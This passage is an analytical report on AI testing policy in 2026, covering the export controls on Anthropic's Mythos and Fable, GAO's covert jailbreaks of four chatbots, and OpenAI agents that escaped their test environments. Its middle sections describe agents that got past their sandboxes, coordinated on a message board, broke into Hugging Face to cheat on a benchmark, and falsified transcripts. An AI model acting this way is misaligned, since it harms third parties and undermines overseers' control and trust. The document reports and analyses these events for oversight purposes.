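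The Congressional Research Service's remaining worry was that the review might be too short to find the risks, and the bill only partly addresses this. Sixty days is long enough to run thorough automated hacking tests and have specialists mark several hundred chemistry answers, but it would be difficult to recruit for and finish an uplift study in that time. The NSA would also have to borrow biologists and weapons chemists from the agencies that the TRAINS taskforce was supposed to connect. With the NSA in charge, testing for three more hazards would be subject to its secrecy and its interest in using the models, so the federation's argument for outside assessors would apply more strongly to the bill than to the order.

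Industry's strongest objection is delay. A two-month wait is a serious disadvantage when competitors release new models every few weeks, and Chinese developers would not have to wait. Supporters can answer that developers already hold back some models for longer when they think they are dangerous, as Anthropic did with Mythos. A mandatory rule would also treat rivals equally, so careful companies would no longer lose time to careless ones.

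The bill was introduced 54 days before the end of the current Congress on 3 January 2027, which is very little time for a measure this contentious, so its sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would also require evaluations of certain models before deployment, has not become law. In the next Congress, a mandatory review would normally need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster and the signature of a president whose own order states that it does not authorize such a review. He could change his mind, as his administration did in the spring when it moved from a light touch toward some form of review after Mythos. Without a comparable shock, Congress is more likely to give the existing voluntary program a legal basis than to compel developers to take part.

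## How testing bore on the release of Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

Executive Order 14409 disclaims any power to license AI models. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used a different law to impose a license requirement on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The department barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic switched both off for all its customers. Before the end of the month, the White House also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Government testers had already examined Anthropic's models, so officials had measurements they could have used.

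### Two products from one model

In April Anthropic offered the first version of Mythos to selected organizations through Project Glasswing rather than releasing it to the public. The organizations were to use it to find and fix weaknesses in important software. About 50 organizations, including the NSA, had access when Anthropic proposed adding roughly 70 companies. The White House refused, as The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* reported. Officials were worried about security. They also thought Anthropic was short of computing power and that new users might leave less of it for the government.

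On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to the public. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable's most important safeguard is a set of classifiers that block harmful requests, the kind of filter that government testers had attacked in 2025. Anthropic set them to block many probably harmless requests too, as a "safety margin". The danger to the public depended on how well the classifiers worked, because a user who got past them completely could use Mythos's hacking skills.

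Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable's safeguards within about two days. They prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

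### From a phone call to an export control

Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, traced the order to a call on Thursday 11 June. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, was talking to White House officials about something else when he mentioned the bypass, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models worried him. But Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which relays a Politico report, cites a person familiar with the discussions who said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. If so, officials were already looking outside their own testing program for evidence about Fable.

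Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met to discuss the model, then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A person close to the company said that they first called around noon on Friday and that Amodei joined about 75 minutes later. In three calls, he argued that the officials had misunderstood a narrow problem. The officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models, and the order arrived at 5:21 pm. The two sides were therefore in contact for about four hours, which may explain why a White House official told reporters of "begging them for hours", as quoted in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, while Anthropic's side complained of a 90-minute ultimatum.

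An export control typically requires a seller to get a government license before sending certain goods or technology abroad. American rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export", so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the order the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model. It warned customers to check any software that passed requests to the models automatically, because a foreign employee might be using them without logging in.

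Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it blocked all users. The government's letter cited national security but gave no details, and officials had presented their evidence only verbally. Anthropic had to infer that the order was based on a report about the bypass. It had reviewed that report, and it disputed the report's importance the same day.

### What the testers had found

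News reports and Anthropic's statements mention seven rounds of testing.

| When | Who tested | What they tested | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks before 9 June | US government, UK AISI and private organizations | Fable's safeguards | No universal jailbreak |
| By 11 June | NSA | Mythos, in an exercise against the agency's own classified systems | Broke into almost all of them within hours |
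| Days before the shutdown | CAISI | The model | Not disclosed |
| 9 to 11 June | Amazon | Fable's safeguards | A bypass that exposed several vulnerabilities |
| 11 and 12 June | Unnamed security researchers | Amazon's claims | Not disclosed |
| After 12 June | Anthropic | Older models, on the tasks in Amazon's report | The older models could do the same |
| By 30 June | CAISI | Fable's old and new safeguards | "Extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic |

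The NSA result is the most alarming and the hardest to check. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* relayed Senator Mark Warner's account of what the agency's director, General Joshua Rudd, told him on 11 June. No agency had confirmed it. Warner did not say which version of Mythos the NSA used or how much its own hackers helped. If the account is accurate, it explains why officials reacted so strongly to any sign that the public could reach Mythos's abilities through Fable. But the exercise measured what Mythos could do, while Amazon's report was about whether Fable's classifiers would hold.

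Transformer reports that CAISI's test, apparently made days before the shutdown, had little influence, and other accounts are consistent with this. Anthropic withdrew Fable three days after its public release, so the test may have been part of the red-teaming that the company says it did with "the US government" before launch. NDTV's list of officials who took part in the discussions includes the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, the White House staff secretary and a deputy chief of staff, but nobody from CAISI or NIST. CAISI's director held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials on Monday, three days after the order.

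According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed by the end of June that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong. Either they already thought so on 12 June and officials overrode them or didn't ask, or they reached that view later and officials acted without waiting for it. In both cases, their measurements of the safeguards did not cause the shutdown. However, this account comes from Anthropic, which benefits most from the praise, and CAISI has not published its own.

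Officials most needed a comparison with older models, because the bypass was dangerous only if it gave users something they could not already get. Government testers had made such comparisons since their first joint evaluations in 2024. Anthropic made this one after the shutdown and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. If a Chinese model could do the same work, foreigners blocked from Fable could still get everything described in Amazon's report. CAISI could probably have run this comparison in a day, because the prompts already existed.

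Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, but outsiders supported it. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, said he had reviewed the research and agreed with Anthropic. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* described the abilities in the Amazon report as "by all accounts" not cutting-edge.

The government had a better argument than the one Anthropic rebutted. According to an earlier CyberScoop article, officials reasoned that if American researchers could get around the classifiers within days, foreign adversaries could too, and might find something worse. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argued similarly that easily broken safeguards on such a model could pose a risk large enough to justify intervention if it came from any other technology.

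The weak point in this argument is the word "easily". Amazon's technique unlocked one kind of request near the edge of what the classifiers block. Government, British and private testers had spent a combined thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Their failure to find one is much stronger evidence about the safeguards than one narrow bypass, although Anthropic expected someone to succeed eventually.

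### What officials said moved them

Officials talked about Anthropic's conduct at least as much as about the bypass. Some of their complaints predated Fable. *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a Washington Post report in The Spokesman-Review, said that officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organizations due to receive Mythos, then learned that roughly 50 more already had it. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic revoked its access, but officials at the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA pushed for export controls while others urged caution. Officials said Anthropic had taken days to identify the new recipients. A person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld the South Korean company's name.

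A senior official blamed the export controls on how Anthropic responded to concerns about Fable (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Other officials said Anthropic seemed unwilling to work with government security experts, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Nairametrics' *Amazon CEO's complaint triggered block on Anthropic AI models* (2026). They also complained that technical staff they had summoned to Washington on Friday morning didn't arrive until Sunday night. Anthropic said its senior technical staff had met officials by video all weekend.

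One official also accused the company of ignoring the voluntary testing regime in Trump's executive order. The charge is weak because agencies had until 1 August to design it.

The complaints about trust are relevant to safety, even though no benchmark measures trust. Anthropic runs Fable's classifiers, and users remain safe only if the company notices new jailbreaks and fixes the gaps. An official who doubts it will has reason to discount a good test result. But unnamed officials made most of these complaints after imposing a drastic measure, when they needed to justify it.

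The Commerce Department signed the order because it administers export controls. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, had been largely outside the debate over Mythos until then, and Bessent, Cairncross and Wiles had led the discussions. According to the Journal, Trump approved the decision although some in the White House feared it would hinder innovation. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, but no account describes its findings as the reason for the order.

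### What Anthropic gave to get Fable back

Anthropic was in a difficult position, with a confidential filing to go public and a recent valuation of $965 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei left the talks largely to others and that co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick. Transformer reported that Bessent and Wiles, who had helped bring about the shutdown, then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

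On 26 June, Lutnick sent a letter allowing "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again (quoted in Geo News, *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models*, 2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first because officials could approve the organizations using it. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after they had been in place for 18 days, and Fable became available again the next day.

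The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained in close cooperation with the government. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Blocked requests to Fable go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities, so a blocked user might still get much the same answer. CAISI tested the classifier before the controls ended, which is the clearest sign in the dispute that federal testers had a part in a safeguard. However, the safeguard addressed a behavior that Anthropic considered harmless.

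Anthropic also made broader commitments, promising expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. It would assign staff to work with government evaluators, provide computing power for their research and share its reports on misuse before publication. Frenkel and Swanson, in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*, reported that Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) quotes a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", including for future models. That comes close to the clearance process that Trump's order had disclaimed. Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and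 approve" Fable (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

Anthropic proposed a way to avoid a repeat. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, with four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
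- how easily someone could discover it.

The proposal didn't specify how to combine these scores, and Amazon's bypass shows why that matters. Suppose each criterion runs from 0 to 3. The bypass might score 0 for capability, since older models could do the same, and 1 for breadth. It might score 3 for ease, because the prompt was simple, and 3 for discoverability once the press had described it. Adding the scores gives 7 out of 12, which looks moderately serious, while multiplying them gives zero. Multiplying fits the risk better, because an easy and well-known bypass that gives an attacker nothing new does no harm, although a government that wanted to intervene would find the sum more useful.

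### The NSA's lost access and the quarrel with Anthropic

In April the White House refused to let more companies use Mythos, partly to protect the government's own access. In June, White House controls interrupted that access for parts of the NSA, as *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on the 24th.

The NSA probably lost access to Mythos 5 because Anthropic switched the model off for everyone, since the order covered foreign nationals and the NSA employs American citizens. The NSA was one of the agencies that had wanted export controls, so its loss of access suggests that officials did not think through the order's consequences. The loss also interrupted the work of people who could have told the White House more about what the model could do. Two days after the report, Lutnick restored access for selected organizations. Complaints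 from intelligence officials may have hastened that, although nobody has reported that they did.

The administration was in another dispute with Anthropic at the time. In March, after tense talks over how the military could use the company's models, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which could limit federal agencies' use of its products. Anthropic sued, and a judge threw out the directive, according to Geo News. The Washington Post also reported older resentments. Anthropic favors regulation and employs several former Biden officials, while the venture capitalist David Sacks and other Trump allies want AI to develop faster.

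Given that history, it is reasonable to ask whether officials would have treated another company's jailbreak the same way. In the first days of the dispute, one official told the Post that the administration did not intend to act against other companies' products, but within two weeks it had done so.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, the White House asked it to limit the model to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed and postponed the full public launch. Because this was a request and not an export control, OpenAI could have refused, though it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's flagship product.

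The reported reason for the delay was the model's advanced capabilities, with no mention of a score, a jailbreak or an agency that had measured those capabilities. The White House is the only reported decision-maker. The administration had approved the model by July. Transformer described CAISI's part in both the delay and the approval as peripheral.

OpenAI objected that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". Testing shows what a model can do, while approving customers determines who gets a valuable product before their competitors. The executive order gave the government a role in both, through early access and a part in choosing trusted partners. In June officials used their power over customers before they had finished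 designing the tests.

The system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable give little sign of federal influence. They credit UK AISI, but not CAISI, with finding vulnerabilities. CAISI may have focused on capabilities instead of safeguards, or asked the companies to keep its findings private. Anthropic did cite federal testing to defend its product, listing the US government among its red-teamers on 12 June and reporting CAISI's favorable judgment on 30 June, but neither statement described a flaw that CAISI had found. In 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic had described flaws that government testers found and the companies then fixed. The public evidence that CAISI's work changes American products was therefore weaker in 2026, although CAISI had agreements with more companies.

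### Unseen advice or a bargaining tool?

Testing might have informed these decisions out of public view. Officials received classified briefings, someone told CAISI's director about the model's abilities, and the NSA may have watched Mythos break into the agency's own systems. People who knew this could reasonably have treated a small hole in Fable's safeguards as an emergency without being able to explain why publicly. The treatment of GPT-5.6 supports this reading. Officials restricted it too, citing its capability, and spite toward Anthropic cannot explain that decision because OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration.

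Another possibility is that officials used access mainly as leverage. If they had wanted only to close the hole that Amazon found, they could have asked for just a better classifier. They also obtained cooperation on future releases, early access, staff and computing power from a company with a share sale to protect. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* presented the expanded access as something Anthropic offered to end the dispute. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode illustrated the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He noted that the same bureau was allowing sales of advanced AI chips to China in exchange for a share of the revenue.

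Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House in 2025, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme caution about security. The blogger thezvi quoted him the day after the shutdown in *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*. Officials could have had both motives. When they shut Fable down, they had a company's report and one day to check it, and no account connects their decision to CAISI's measurements. By the time they brought it back, CAISI had tested the repair, and Lutnick could cite his department's analysis. So the testing probably mattered more for ending the restriction than for imposing it, perhaps because it gave officials a respectable reason to retreat.

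The NSA exercise is the only test that could overturn this judgment. If it took place as Warner described and the officials who met on 12 June knew of it, a government test did influence the most drastic AI decision of the year. But an intelligence agency would have run that test, on Mythos, and neither Anthropic's customers nor most of Congress could have examined the results. CAISI's tests of Fable's safeguards, which addressed the question officials were arguing about, would still have mattered less.

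## Loss-of-control incidents and tests done outside the federal program

On 16 July 2026, two weeks after Fable became available again, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. It had reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking skills, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

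The June disputes were about how people might misuse a model. In July, models acted outside their operators' control, a danger Lutnick did not mention in his 2025 mission for the testing center.

### What happened during the tests

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text. On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on it. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a research model the company did not plan to release. The agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products because the company wanted to see what the models could do.

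OpenAI had set up the agents to work alone and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, left messages for one another and broke into Hugging Face, where they took login credentials and a limited amount of private data. They then gained full control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. An OpenAI security alert exposed the activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

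The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. Those 198 were 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that came up on the agents' message board. Many agents already had the right answer by cheating, but their logs show that they expected the scoring software to check how they had got it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scoring. OpenAI's version of the software did not check how agents got their answers, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

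Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems at three organizations, the earliest in April. Anthropic and Irregular, a company that runs some of its tests, had misunderstood each other and left the test machines online. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access and that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

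Anthropic later found another case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accessed outside systems in January. The company searched about 481 million transcripts to find all four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

### Who investigated

OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, released a 91-page analysis the same day (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist had spent six days at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some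 agents refused, but at the attack's height, more than 90 percent of those active on the board joined in quickly, even though they described the activity in their logs as out of scope and unethical.

The three researchers took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but the researchers could state whether it had cut anything important. They said it had not, except where the text noted a cut. The scope that OpenAI set limited the report more than the cuts did. The researchers looked mostly at 7 to 13 July and did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network or the company's response.

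OpenAI's response most needed outside scrutiny. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. OpenAI has admitted this, but the only public account of why nobody stopped the agents comes from the company itself.

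The federal government's known role was small. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cited people familiar with the investigation who said that someone had notified the FBI before OpenAI noticed its agents' activity. Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* reported that officials were following events. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued joint advice on such incidents. OpenAI named METR, Redwood and the security company CrowdStrike as its outside investigators or advisers, and Anthropic named Irregular and said it was discussing a review with METR. Neither company mentioned a federal tester. CAISI may have received a private briefing, but it published no examination of either company's incidents.

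The federal program tests models when a company is about to release them. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was for internal use only, so no planned release would have prompted a government test. Executive Order 14409 also ties early access to a planned release, even one limited to selected partners. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before deployment and that testing them just before release is not enough. The 2026 agreements might allow CAISI to examine an internal model, but developers are not required to offer one.

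Private groups have taken over much of this work. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on the incident in September. In October METR and Redwood reported finding several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents during a three-week attempt to defeat it. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, about seven times the testing center's regular yearly allocation. Unlike a government, however, it cannot compel a company to let it investigate.

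### Does a hacking test already cover loss of control?

A defender of the federal program could argue that its hacking tests already measured the right thing. To escape a secure test environment, an agent must find and exploit a flaw. A model that can't do this will stay inside regardless of its tendencies, so a low hacking score rules out escape. A high score is a warning even if the model has never misbehaved. The test is cautious because it assumes the worst about the model's behavior.

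Hacking scores are also more stable than measures of propensity, because a model may behave differently with another prompt, other tools or signs that it is being tested. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises the surrounding infrastructure while it works on ExploitGym. That rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, so no single figure describes the model's propensity.

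The argument worked better when models were weak. By July 2026, the best American models could complete most of the simulated attack on a company that CAISI and UK AISI used to assess Kimi K3. When all the leading models can break into networks, hacking scores no longer help identify which ones will do so unasked.

The hacking test is also based on the assumption that loss of control takes unusual skill, but Anthropic's models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, once a mistake had put them online. The table compares the four models for which the companies described the decisive moment.

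| Model | Hacking skill involved | Behavior when there were signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research model | High, including previously unknown flaws | Most agents on the message board continued, and some refused |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Basic | Recognized in all four runs that the target was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Basic | Suspected that it was on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation |
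| Anthropic's research model | Basic | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

All three Claude models would have scored above the skill level needed for these break-ins on a capability test, but they differed in how they used that skill. Anthropic warned against reading much into the comparison because each model faced a different scenario. It also considered its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. That fairly describes how the models got online, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 carried on in all four runs.

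Most capability tests score one agent at a time, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents on the message board reached milestones that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A test of isolated agents would miss both the added capability and the willingness to help other agents that produced it.

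An agent could do damage without breaking into anything, because companies give their own agents access to code, computers and research data. METR's first Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, therefore separated the means of causing harm from motive and opportunity. Hacking tests measure only the means. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major companies. METR wanted companies to log such cases and find out which conditions in training or use had led to the behavior.

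Measuring propensity is difficult partly because the worst behavior is rare. Anthropic found unauthorized access in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a tester who ran a model 1,000 times would have about a 96 percent chance of seeing no cases. The tester would need roughly 70,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

But the cases were concentrated in a few situations. Four of Anthropic's six runs came from a single scenario, in which the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. OpenAI's cases came mostly from tasks that its models could not solve. Testers can create such situations inside a sealed network and run each one a few hundred times. For example, they could assign an impossible task or include what looks like an open connection to someone else's server. They would learn how the model behaves under pressure without 70,000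 ordinary runs, although they could still miss situations they didn't think to build.

A model with reduced safeguards is enough to test capability, but to test propensity, testers would also have to compare it with the version customers get, because OpenAI's result suggests that the two could differ a hundredfold.

Capability tests are still needed, because a model's capability limits how much damage its bad behavior can do. But the July incidents are strong evidence that they can't replace tests of propensity. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

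### What the testing center has done about propensity

Paul Christiano, the testing center's head of AI safety, is well placed to lead this work. He founded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit from which METR separated in 2023. His presence suggests that the center takes the subject seriously, but it does not show that the center has a testing program. The center appears to have published no study of propensity under his name, and in its evaluations of named models since 2024 it has not reported how often a model goes beyond its instructions.

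Some of its published work comes close. The shutdown tasks in the 2024 o1 evaluation measured a relevant ability, but only on instruction.

Of the center's tests, the hijacking tests of Chinese models, which measure whether a model obeys planted instructions, come closest to covering loss of control. In July, OpenAI described an agent whose log recorded that it should not run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. The agent went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The center could adapt its hijacking tests to this kind of failure by having a fellow agent, instead of an attacker, give the misleading instruction.

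It may already hold useful data as well, because the logs that its staff read to find broken tools would also show an agent scanning machines outside its task or tampering with the scoring. Counting such events in each cyber evaluation would add little cost. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they checked, so testers would need a separate record that the agent could not alter.

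Lutnick's instruction to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" no longer rules out work on propensity, because the July incidents demonstrated loss-of-control risk. If the center still publishes nothing on propensity, the cause is more likely to be a shortage of money or staff, or instructions from senior officials, than the wording of its mission.

### Britain's institute under the same label

Britain adopted the security label before the United States did. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Lutnick took "safety" out of the American institute's name less than four months later, and the US government also dropped some of the same concerns.

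UK AISI is also close to the intelligence services. Transformer reported that it works with the National Cyber Security Centre and that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. If security work necessarily led to secrecy, UK AISI would be at least as secretive as the American center.

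Its contribution to testing American models is easier to see. Developers credited it, not CAISI, with finding vulnerabilities in the summer's major releases, and Transformer judged that it routinely finds weaknesses other government agencies overlook.

The UK's AI Security Institute remained interested in loss of control after its change of name. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as intended. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that the institute published technical guidance in October 2026 on gaps in how developers evaluate frontier models.

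The label alone, then, can't explain the narrower American record. UK AISI's larger budget and staff could by themselves account for its running more tests and finding more vulnerabilities. Money does not explain the lack of published American scores, because publishing the results of a finished evaluation costs little. The American center published scores in 2024, when it was new and had a similar budget.

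The need for companies' consent does not explain it either. UK AISI also depends on voluntary access and has less leverage than the US government. Developers have continued to cooperate with it even though some of its findings about their safeguards became public.

The remaining explanation is the center's position in government. The White House removed its director in April 2026 and stopped its reports in June, and no comparable intervention at UK AISI is publicly known. The comparison is imperfect because most of the companies UK AISI tests are American, so British ministers have less to lose when a product does badly. But that difference also points to the institution and the political leaders above it as the cause. The national security framing still affected which hazards the US chose to test, but the British case shows that officials could have kept loss of control on the list under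 the same framing.

### The covert tests for Congress

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, tested AI models without anyone's agreement. In spring 2026 its investigators opened ordinary accounts with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, without telling the companies, and tried to get help planning attacks. GAO finished the report on 16 October and released it on 18 November.

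GAO investigators chose four widely used American AI products from survey and web traffic data, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. They randomly assigned two to a scenario in which an explosive device causes mass casualties, and two to an attack on the electrical grid that causes economic damage. Each product's safeguards responded by refusing requests, deleting messages or suspending accounts, but the investigators got past them each time. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that every product supplied usable information, including targets and methods, in less than 12 hours. GAO withheld the prompts and techniques and did not reveal which product gave which answers.

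The investigators then checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts. A bomb squad commander confirmed that the explosive devices would detonate, GAO's Kevin Walsh said in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. GAO judged the plans "largely viable". The plans still contained mistakes, such as inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and the wrong date for the intended event, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. For safety reasons, the investigators did not test every instruction.

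The four tests show that a product's safeguards can fail, since one failure is enough to prove that. They provide very little evidence of how often it happens. Each product was tested only once, and a product whose safeguards fail just 5 percent of the time could still fail a single test. If the four tests were repeated trials of one product in one scenario, four failures out of four would suggest a true failure rate above about 47 percent. But they involved two scenarios and four companies, so even that rough figure is doubtful. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results could not support a ranking of the products.

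GAO's tests also don't measure uplift. GAO acknowledged that the information was not new, but said the chatbots had assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. In a response quoted in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, Anthropic correctly objected that GAO had no comparison with people who did the same work without a model. GAO conceded that a controlled comparison would be useful but said it was outside the scope of its work. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience to complete the plans, so a novice might have got less out of the same answers.

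OpenAI asked GAO to separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators had added. OpenAI also reran the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model, which generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives, but GAO did not verify that result. All four companies said their products had improved since the spring. That is plausible, but confirming it would require another round of covert tests.

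Even so, GAO named the products, described the method and stated what went wrong, none of which the testing center had done in public for American products since 2024. Its subject, terrorism, was clearly a security matter, and it dealt with the danger of publication by leaving out the recipes. Walsh said there was "rigorous internal debate" before the release. GAO could hold that debate itself because it answers to Congress and used public accounts. The White House could not order it to stay silent, and no company could punish it by withdrawing access.

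Because GAO tested covertly, it saw only products that were already on sale, with their safeguards on. It therefore could not have warned anyone before a release or found what the models could do without filters. It also would not have found what OpenAI's agents did in July, because its investigators asked chatbots for dangerous help and did not watch agents work on an unrelated task.

Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the study, expects to chair the Senate's homeland security committee when Democrats take control in January 2027. She has promised an early hearing on AI safety and said she would look into requiring more rigorous testing.
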